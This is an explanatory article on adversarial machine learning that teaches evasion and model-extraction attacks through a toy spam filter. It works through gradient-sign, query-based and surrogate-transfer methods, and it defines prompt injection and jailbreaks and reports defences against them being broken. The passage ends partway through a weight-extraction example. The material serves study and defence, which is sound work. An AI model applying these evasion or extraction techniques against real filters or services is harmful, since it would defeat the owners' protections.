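# Red teaming models against evasion and extraction attacks, and auditing model outputs as well as code

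## Models, code and the people who test them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. In an evasion attack, an attacker crafts an input to make a trained model give a wrong output they want. For example, a filter might deliver a spam message, or a chatbot might answer a request it should refuse. In an extraction attack, an attacker uses a model's answers to copy its behaviour or recover the numbers inside it. Both attacks can be carried out through ordinary use of the model, by sending inputs and reading the outputs, without breaking into a computer. A red team is a group that tries such attacks with the owner's permission, ideally before a real attacker does.

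### What the programmer wrote and what training chose

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. Its weights, a set of learned numbers, determine the output for each input. A working system also includes two pieces of ordinary software. Training code reads examples and produces the weights. Serving code loads the weights, converts each incoming item into a form the model accepts, runs the model and acts on the result.

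A spam filter small enough to work by hand shows where the one ends and the other begins. Suppose that the filter takes three measurements of every message: a, the number of sales words per hundred words; b, the number of words typical of private letters per hundred words; and c, the number of links per hundred words. It then computes a score,

s = 2a − b + 3c − 4

and flags the message as spam if s is above 0. A message with (a, b, c) = (1.5, 1, 1) scores 3 − 1 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the filter flags it.

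The programmer wrote the code that counts words and links, multiplies each count by a number, adds up the results and compares the total with 0. The programmer also wrote the training code, which takes messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate and searches for numbers that reproduce those labels with few errors. Training produced the 2, the −1, the 3 and the −4, and different mail would have produced different numbers. If the filter had been trained on mail from an office where colleagues send each other links all day, it might multiply c by 1 instead of 3. The same message would then score −1 and reach the inbox, even though every line of code was the same.

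Real filters work in much the same way. In naive Bayes, a standard method for spam filters, the programmer writes a counting rule, and the filter gets its numbers by applying that rule to mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets out the arithmetic. Each word present in a message adds to its spam score the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages therefore adds ln 8, or about 2.1.

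An experiment in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) gives some idea of how much a filter's resistance to evasion depends on its weights alone. They trained two spam filters, one with naive Bayes and one with a method called maximum entropy, on the same 500,000 messages from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether a given word occurs. Both applied the toy filter's rule, a weighted sum compared with a threshold, so a reviewer who saw only the rule could not have told them apart. Lowd and Meek then simulated an attacker who tried to disguise a spam message by changing as few words as possible, chosen from a list of 23,000. The median attack took about 261,000 test messages against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the maximum-entropy filter, and the worst runs took about 6.5 million and 646,000. Lowd and Meek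 attributed the difference to the maximum-entropy filter having more large weights, which meant that a disguise took fewer changed words (a median of 10, against 23 for naive Bayes).

The weights do not fully determine how a filter behaves. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds themselves, at the point where each filter wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. The −4 in the toy filter is also a threshold, and an operator could change it to −3 without retraining. Serving code can also limit how many messages one sender may submit, or hide the score. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that most AI systems, including chatbots and self-driving cars, embed one or more models in many layers of traditional software, and that attackers target the weakest link wherever it is. A large language model system also combines weights with ordinary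 code, but it has billions of weights where the toy filter has four numbers.

### What an attacker can see

A query is one input sent to a model together with the answer it returns. The answer may be a bare decision ("flagged") or include a score, such as the 1 in the example or a probability. Someone who sees the score learns how far a message was from the decision threshold, as well as which side it fell on.

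An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can inspect its weights and code. The standard reference for these terms is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, AI 100-2. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines white-box attacks a little more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The definition also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. Gray-box attacks fall between the two extremes. For example, someone who has read the toy filter's serving code but has not seen the weights would know that the score is a weighted sum of three particular counts, but would not know the four numbers.

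Most outsiders have black-box access at best, and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. Testers still study white-box attacks because a defence that stops an attacker with full knowledge of the model should also stop one who knows less. For models with published weights, every attacker does have white-box access, and Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can no longer fix the copies already released.

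The NIST taxonomy distinguishes an attacker's knowledge of a system from the attacker's capabilities, of which it lists six. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs that the model receives in use. An attacker may also have query access, or work under a "label limit", which is really a restriction because the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. A spammer normally controls the inputs. Changing the 3 in the toy filter's weights to a 0 would require control of the model, which is much rarer, and an attacker who had it would have little need to disguise the wording of messages.

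### Threat models, and where the subject began

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. For the toy filter, the attacker might be a spammer who wants one particular advertisement delivered. The spammer sees only whether a test account received each attempt, may reword the text but has to keep the link to the shop, and can make 500 attempts before the operator closes the account. Writing down such details makes the claim that the filter "resists attack" testable. The claim can become false if one of them changes, for instance if the spammer can make 50,000 attempts.

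Early papers on spam filtering show how much such assumptions matter. Vassilev and colleagues trace the study of evasion back to theoretical work of 1988, but the practical subject took shape around spam in 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues described a pattern familiar to filter makers. Naive Bayes filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The filter makers adapted, and the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for tracking gradual change in data would not solve the problem, because they do not allow for data that change in response to the filter itself.

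Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains by getting a message past the filter, but every change to the message has a cost, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The adversary therefore looks for the cheapest disguise that works and uses it only if it costs less than the gain. To make the calculation possible, the researchers assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters, including the filter's learned probabilities, though they granted that this was unlikely in practice.

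Lowd and Meek objected to exactly that assumption a year later. Their attacker does not know the weights. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to see what happens. A cost function a(x) puts a price on each altered message x, according to how far it departs from the advertisement the spammer would ideally send. With c(x) = 0 standing for "let through", the target is the minimal adversarial cost:

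MAC = the smallest a(x) among all messages x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek named the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. They call a family of filters learnable if an attacker can always find a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the one they want to send, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker needs to learn only enough about the filter to defeat it, which places the 2005 paper close to the common origin of evasion and extraction.

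For filters with yes-or-no features, where every changed word counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always get through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their simulated attacker came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time and never exceeded it by more than 50%. Those figures leave out the runs in which the attacker could not get started, which were 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the maximum-entropy one. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually get round this difficulty by starting from another pair of messages. For anyone operating a filter, I think the larger gap is that the simulated filters did not change. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter helps against tomorrow's retrained one.

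### Where evasion and extraction sit among other attacks

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy replaces one from 2023. It covers predictive models, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models, and sorts attacks on both by the stage when they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, it lists three goals: violating integrity (making the model give wrong outputs that serve the attacker), availability (stopping others from using the model) or privacy (gaining access to restricted information).

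| Attack | Stage | Goal in the taxonomy | With the toy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Reword an advertisement until its score is no longer above 0 |
| Model extraction | Use | Privacy | Work out the 2, −1, 3 and −4 from the filter's answers |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Slip spam labelled "legitimate" into the training mail, so that the next weights are more lenient |
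| Attacks on data privacy | Use | Privacy | Find out whether a certain person's letter was among the training mail |

Model extraction is classed as a privacy attack, even though the four numbers in the toy filter are nobody's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that security specialists would usually speak of confidentiality here, but researchers in this field now use "privacy" for leaks of both the model and its training data. An extraction attack here means one that takes the model itself, while "data extraction" and "training data extraction" mean getting a generative model to reproduce text or images that it learned from.

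Poisoning differs from evasion in its timing. A poisoner corrupts the training data, or sometimes the weights directly, and the damage appears later, whereas an evader leaves the model unchanged. Backdoor attacks combine the two by planting a pattern during training and then including it in an input after release to trigger an error.

For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model. In the taxonomy, a jailbreak is an input that does this directly. A jailbreak also fits the definition of evasion given above, since someone crafts the input to obtain an output the model should have withheld.

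The taxonomy excludes failures that nobody provoked. It also excludes conventional break-ins, such as an attack on the servers that host a model, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover. It is not presented as complete; by its count, the literature since 2021 exceeded 11,354 papers by July 2024.

### Red teams, penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

People use these four terms loosely, and the activities overlap. What separates them is mostly the question that each is meant to answer.

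A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to reach an attacker's goal under a stated threat model. For the spammer described earlier, the team tries to get the advertisement delivered within 500 attempts and reports whether and how it succeeded. Sinha and colleagues, who write from the older tradition of red teaming in cybersecurity, treat imitating a realistic adversary as the defining feature of the work. The NIST glossary defines red teaming more broadly, as any structured testing effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws in an AI system. That definition would include probing a chatbot with no particular attacker in mind.

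A penetration test usually means an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a given set of machines, networks or applications. A typical finding for the toy filter would be an administration page with a default password. A red team might use that page too, if its rules allowed it, since anyone who can edit the filter's weights can get any message delivered. But a penetration tester could examine the whole installation, find only sound passwords and up-to-date libraries, and never test whether a reworded advertisement gets past the filter.

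There is some evidence that AI red teams and cyber red teams each overlook what the other attacks. Drawing on an earlier review, Sinha and colleagues charted 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers reported no planning stage before the exercise, no scanning and no exploitation of ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, and Sinha and colleagues use the count to argue for merging the two professions. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that adopting cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Even so, a company that hires only one kind of team should probably check which parts of its system remain untested.

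A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, so it can be used to compare models. The toy filter might sort 9,800 of 10,000 labelled messages correctly and score 98%. But nobody wrote those messages with this filter in mind, and a spammer needs only one message that works. The score is a fair estimate of how the filter will perform on similar mail, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen once a sender starts to adapt.

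An audit compares a system with stated criteria and reaches a finding on each. For the toy filter, one criterion might be that it flags no more than one in a hundred legitimate messages in any language. A code review inspects the source code, dependencies and configuration used to train and serve the model. An output audit examines what the model returns for chosen or sampled inputs. A code review of the toy filter would confirm that the program counts links correctly and compares the score with 0, but a filter that passes this review could still deliver well-crafted spam. To find out how often the filter flags legitimate messages in Portuguese, the auditor has to send some through it and count.

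## Evasion: inputs chosen to make a model err

A spammer whose advertisement the toy filter blocks has a search problem: to find a disguise that gets through and still sells. Evasion attacks in general have this form. Let f be the model, x the input that the attacker starts from, A(x) the set of altered inputs that would still serve the attacker's purpose, and T the set of outputs that the attacker would accept. Evasion then means:

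find an x′ in A(x) such that f(x′) is in T

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong output, such as "yield" for a picture of a stop sign. The two are the same for a model with only two possible outputs, such as a spam filter.

Researchers who work on images usually describe A(x) by a single number, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any one feature may change:

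|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The NIST taxonomy defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays similar to the original but produces the output the attacker chose. Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost measures how small a successful change can be, instead of testing whether a change of a given size is enough.

The toy filter, with its weights of 2, −1 and 3, gave the message (1.5, 1, 1) a score of 1. To lower the score, the spammer moves each measurement against the sign of its weight, so sales words and links go down and private words go up. A step of 0.17 in each gives (1.33, 1.17, 0.83), and

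s = 2(1.33) − 1.17 + 3(0.83) − 4 = −0.02

The message passes. In a text of 600 words, this amounts to about one sales word fewer, one private word more and one link fewer. (Words come in whole numbers, so the real message would move by 1/6 in each measurement and score exactly 0, which also passes.)

The smallest change that disguises the spam depends on how the spammer defines size. If only the largest single change counts, it is best to spread the changes over all three measurements. If the total counts, it is best to cut only links, because they have the largest weight. A cut of 1/3 is then enough, compared with a total of 1/2 when the changes are spread.

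### Why many small changes add up

There are eight ways to move three measurements up or down by 0.17 each, and only one gets this message through. Careless rewording would probably miss it, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights finds it immediately. That advantage grows with the number of features.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out why. In a model that adds up weighted features, the largest change in score that an attacker can cause within the limit ε is

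ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For the toy filter, that is 0.17 × 6 = 1.02. The sum has one term per feature, so if ε and the average weight stay the same, the change in score grows in proportion to n. With 3,000 features of the same average weight, changing each by 0.00017 would move the score just as far. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. With 3,000 equally weighted features, a coordinated change moves the score about 55 times as far as a random one typically does. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy photographs but fail on a picture that looks untouched.

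Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a simple linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its inputs have enough features. They were objecting to earlier explanations, which attributed the vulnerability to the complexity and non-linearity of neural networks. Their argument shows that linear behaviour is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, but not that it accounts for all of them in a deep network.

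### Ordinary errors, poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks

An error is an evasion if someone chose the input because it would cause the error. A filter that misclassifies 2% of messages may make all of those errors without anyone intending them. An attacker doesn't have to alter the input. A spammer who notices that an ordinary advertisement gets through the filter, and sends it to a million people, has evaded the filter with an unaltered input (x′ = x). Poisoning is easier to distinguish from evasion than accidental error is, because poisoning changes the model f itself.

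In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The NIST taxonomy uses "evasion" only for attacks on predictive models and lists prompt injection among the attacks on generative ones. In both kinds of attack, the attacker searches for an input that produces a certain output. But in prompt injection, the model usually reads the text accurately and follows it as a command when the user only wanted it summarised, rather than missing a correct label. The attacker also controls only part of the input and may never see the output.

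A jailbreak is closer to evasion. Here x is a request that the model refuses, A(x) contains every prompt that would get the attacker the same help, and T contains the answers that provide it. But the definition becomes vaguer, because there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts, and because deciding whether an answer belongs in T takes judgement, since a model may give half the help requested, or help that is wrong. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to the original wording, so a guarantee of the form "no change smaller than ε will work" has little value against jailbreaks, even if someone could prove it. Some chatbots have a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers, and getting past it is evasion in the narrow sense, like getting past a spam filter.

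### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For the toy filter, it is the list of weights, (2, −1, 3), for every message. In a neural network it varies with the input, but an attacker with white-box access can compute it by backpropagation, the calculation used in training.

Training works with a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the correct answer is y. Training changes θ to make J smaller. A gradient attack leaves θ alone and changes x to make J larger. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

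x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each feature. For a spam message, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs for the toy filter are (−, +, −), and the formula gives the calculation above. In a linear model, no other change within the limit lowers the score further. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but can make the change more visible.

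In a network, the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x, and one big step may land somewhere useless. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any feature outside the limit back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.17 and α = 0.05, the toy message's sales-word count would go from 1.5 to 1.45, 1.40 and 1.35. The fourth step would reach 1.30, and the projection would move it back to 1.33. Testers usually run the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck. Even if every run fails, an adversarial example may still exist.

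### Attacks through queries alone

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute a gradient, but can often estimate one. If the toy filter returns scores, adding 0.1 to the sales-word count raises the score by 0.2, so the weight is 2. Four queries, one for the original message and one for each measurement changed in turn, give all three weights. They also give the −4, so the attacker has extracted the whole filter. For a picture with 3,072 numbers, the same approach would take more than 3,000 queries per step. Practical score-based attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once, more or less at random, and keeping the changes that help.

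Decision-based attacks, which work without scores, search for the boundary where a tiny change flips the model's answer. Suppose the spammer also has a private letter with measurements (0, 4, 0), which the filter passes with a score of −8. Mixing the two messages in different proportions gives a line between them, and each query can halve the segment that must contain the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length, at about (1.33, 1.33, 0.89). The spammer can then search along the boundary for a point closer to the original advertisement.

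An attacker can also use the target's answers to train a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples on the surrogate with full knowledge of its weights, and submit them to the target. This works to the extent that the examples transfer, meaning that inputs made to fool one model also fool another.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested evasion attacks on commercial services. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained models for customers, and got back a classifier that was about 95% accurate. They couldn't see its weights or design, and could only submit an image and read off a digit. They built two surrogates of the classifier, one starting from 150 digits and the other from 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81% and 67% accurate.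 They then used each surrogate to apply the fast gradient sign method to 10,000 test images, with ε = 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the better surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the other.

They repeated the attack on models that Amazon and Google had trained for them, each about 92% accurate on normal digits. Using a simple surrogate trained on 800 queries, they got Amazon's model to misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's to misclassify 88.94%.

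Such rough copies can be good enough because the attack formula uses only signs. A surrogate of the toy filter with weights of 1, −2 and 2 instead of 2, −1 and 3 would misjudge plenty of mail, but its weights have the same signs, so it would give the spammer the right direction. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the targets'. In a test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as surrogates with 71%. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) adds that adversarial examples tend to occupy continuous regions along the gradient's direction, not tiny isolated pockets, so an attacker does not have to aim precisely. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes transfer between different types of model as well as within one type, which helps an attacker who cannot tell what kind of model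 a service uses.

These are high rates on an easy task. A limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by almost a third of the full range, though Papernot and colleagues say that people could still read the digits. On the traffic signs, more than 98% of the altered images fooled the surrogate, but only 64% to 69% fooled the target. As ε grew, MetaMind's model increasingly classified digits as 4 or 8 regardless of what they were, so an attacker who needed a specific wrong answer would have had less success.

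### Malware, road signs and Go

Small changes to pixels are convenient for research, and the NIST taxonomy notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values are continuous. The definition is harder to apply to other inputs.

A malware detector sorts programs into benign and malicious. A program that looks benign but no longer runs is useless to the attacker, so A(x) contains only files that still do the same harm. Changing a single byte can break a program, yet the attacker may add any amount of material that the program never uses, so a limit on the size of the change does not describe A(x). The gradient may show which features to change, but the attacker then has to produce a working program that has those features. A tester who has changed only the list of features has not yet shown that any real file would get past the detector.

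Evasion is harder with a physical object, because the attacker controls the object but not the picture the camera takes of it. Papernot and colleagues altered a digital image of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a yield sign. On a road, the attacker would have to alter the sign itself, and the camera would record it from changing distances and angles and in different light. Even a small rotation can be enough to spoil an adversarial image, so the attacker has to find an alteration that works across most of these conditions. Researchers have done this with a printed toy turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle from practically any angle. The change need not be subtle either. A strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign was enough to mislead the camera system of an older Tesla, although passers-by could easily see the tape. Critics of this research point out that someone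 who wants cars to miss a stop sign could just take it down. That would not be evasion, since the model would correctly detect no sign, but a sensible threat model for a car would include it.

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They gave the attacker gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not see the weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, which played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game.

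The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

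In these games, the adversary doesn't make a small change to an original input x. It may make any legal move, and it reaches the fatal position only if KataGo's own moves allow it. Since the change has no limit, the adversary could be winning through better play rather than an attack. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats strong human players, but human amateurs beat the adversary. So the adversary isn't good at Go, and wins by exploiting a particular weakness. The version of the definition with ε doesn't cover this case, but the general one with A(x) and T does if A is the set of positions that legal play can reach and T is the set of losing replies.

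### Training on attacks, and proving that none exists

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and add the resulting inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field combined with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in A(x) ]

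The part in brackets is an attack, usually projected gradient descent, that looks for the worst permitted version of each training example. The outer part is ordinary training on those versions. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the worst change lowers a spam message's score under a linear filter by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights that still separate spam from other mail. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's observation that messages were easier to disguise from the filter with more large weights.

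Papernot and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on digits. They trained one model against changes of up to 0.15 and another against changes of up to 0.3, then attacked both through a surrogate. With changes of 0.3, the attack fooled the first model 38.54% of the time and the second only 1.31%. With changes of 0.4, the rates rose to 71.25% and 10.30%. The training helped against changes of the size it had used, but less against larger ones.

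Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no x′ in A(x) changes the output. The toy filter is simple enough to certify by hand. A change of at most ε in each measurement can lower the score by at most 6ε, and the message's score starts at 1, so no change smaller than 1/6 can get it through. The successful step of 0.17 is just above that limit. For a neural network, one method tracks the whole range of permitted inputs through the layers to bound the possible outputs. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A clear enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size would reverse the result.

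A certificate covers one input and one definition of A(x), so the bound of 1/6 does not apply if a spammer rewrites the advertisement from scratch. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, draws on an earlier review to note that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale well to larger ones. The NIST taxonomy describes most defences in current use as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they don't.

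### Why defences have to face adaptive attacks

An attack may fail because of its own limitations rather than the strength of the defence. Papernot and colleagues found a clear case when they tested defensive distillation, which trains a model on the softened probabilities of an earlier model. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it directly on the defended model but succeeded when they computed it on a surrogate, so an attacker with less access did better than one with full access. Distillation had caused gradient masking: it had flattened the gradients around the training examples, which left the direct attack with no direction to follow, but it had not removed the adversarial examples. The surrogate had not been through distillation, so its gradients could still be used to find them.

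An adaptive attacker would have continued despite the flattened gradients and targeted whatever the defence depended on. If a defence adds a detector for suspicious inputs, for instance, the attacker searches for an input that fools both the model and the detector.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, sets a minimum standard for testing defences on images. It combines three gradient-based attacks with one that uses only scores, and it has no settings for a tester to get wrong. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack was run on more than 50 published defences, and that their robustness had often been overstated by more than ten percentage points. Because its attacks are fixed, AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive attack on an unusual defence. It also tests only one kind of change to an image at a time. *Auto-ART* describes another benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths,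 and accuracy against the worst of them fell below random guessing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 recent defences that were meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

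Zhang argues that the research literature makes defences look worse than they are. An attack paper needs to show only one success, often under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across models, data and every adaptation of the attack. In 16 reviews of AI security, Zhang counted citations to 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, and in a review of black-box attacks the ratio of attack to defence papers was more than 34 to 1. Zhang's argument is a good reason to check the threat model behind an alarming success rate. But it is hard to see how defences could be held to a lower standard, because a real attacker also needs only one input that works.

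### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to test image models trained to resist evasion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models in the leaderboard's four categories with ordinary models for the same task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A limit of 8/255 means that an attack may change each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

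| Test | Models | Mean accuracy, normal images | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean cost against the same or a similar design without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value within 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall (Euclidean) change within 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value within 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
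| ImageNet, each value within 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit correctly classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.28% of attacked ones. This is progress, since an ordinary network gets almost none of the attacked images right. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when an attacker makes changes that most people would overlook, even though the task has only ten classes and researchers have worked on it for years. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

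The last column is Bunzel's main contribution, since papers on robust models rarely report how much normal accuracy was lost. The estimates are somewhat rough because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one. With only exact matches, the average loss is 4 to 14 points, depending on the test. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the added robustness doesn't justify the extra errors in everyday use.

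### The attempts to repair Go programs

A robust system should be easier to build for Go. The programs already play far better than people, the attacker has few possible moves, and there is no fundamental conflict between playing well in general and playing well under attack. The weakness was also known, and people could explain to a beginner how to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs.

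KataGo's developer had already built one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from hand-written positions that contained the ring-shaped trap. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the repaired program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. They also found a new attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and it won 91% of games at a moderate search depth. The developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data. Another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply.

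For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. A new adversary that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final program, using less than 5% of that program's training compute. The attack became less effective when the program searched more deeply, so the training had at least made the program harder to exploit.

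The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs that are vulnerable to the ring-shaped trap. Like KataGo, they all used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, and it lost in the same way.

Most of the successful attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a program that had learned to handle one version could still lose to another. With the network type ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same weaknesses. They think a robust Go program may be possible, but only with significant design changes.

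## Extraction: copying a model from its answers

The spammer learned all of the toy filter's numbers with four queries, which was more than they needed to get one advertisement delivered. A rival filter company might want those numbers because, with the 2, −1, 3 and −4, it could sort its customers' mail without collecting messages, paying people to label them or training a model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls the rival's motive "theft" and the spammer's motive "reconnaissance".

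### Four goals

A thief wants a surrogate that does the job well, so what counts is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the surrogate gives the correct answer. Someone on reconnaissance wants to know what the target will do, including where it goes wrong. For that purpose the measure is fidelity, the share of inputs for which surrogate and target agree. With f for the target, g for the surrogate and y for the correct answer:

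accuracy = Pr[ g(x) = y ]

fidelity = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ]

Suppose the toy filter sorts 90 of 100 test messages correctly. A surrogate that sorts all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the filter on the ten messages the filter gets wrong. A surrogate that matches the filter on every message, including the ten mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. The rival company would prefer the more accurate surrogate, and the spammer would prefer the one that copies the mistakes.

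Recovering the weights is a more demanding goal. Fidelity is an average over some collection of inputs, so a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity may still differ from its target on the inputs that matter. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. For neural networks, queries cannot get an attacker any closer than that, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a common type of network, for example, each neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

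The fourth goal, acquiring a capability, matters most for language models. A company that already has a model may want only one of a competitor's abilities, such as writing code. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) calls this "capability stealing". The attacker succeeds if its own model improves, whether or not it otherwise resembles the target.

### Stolen files, recovered data and permitted copies

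An intruder who copies the weights file from a server gets the exact weights without querying the model. This is a conventional break-in with conventional defences.

Recovering training data is also a different aim, though extraction can reduce the number of queries needed. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the model's answers, but it took about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries. They then ran the reconstruction on the copy, which they could query without limit or charge, and the faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the real model.

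Authorised distillation is the hardest to tell apart from extraction. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The computation is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed, so an outsider who looked only at the training code couldn't tell authorised distillation from extraction.

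### Solving for the toy filter's weights

In the evasion example, the filter returned its raw score. Commercial services more often return a probability, usually by putting the score s through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and large positive scores into probabilities close to 1. It hides very little, because anyone can run it backwards:

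s = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An attacker who knows that the filter adds up three weighted measurements sends one message in which all three are 0, then three messages in which a single measurement is 1.

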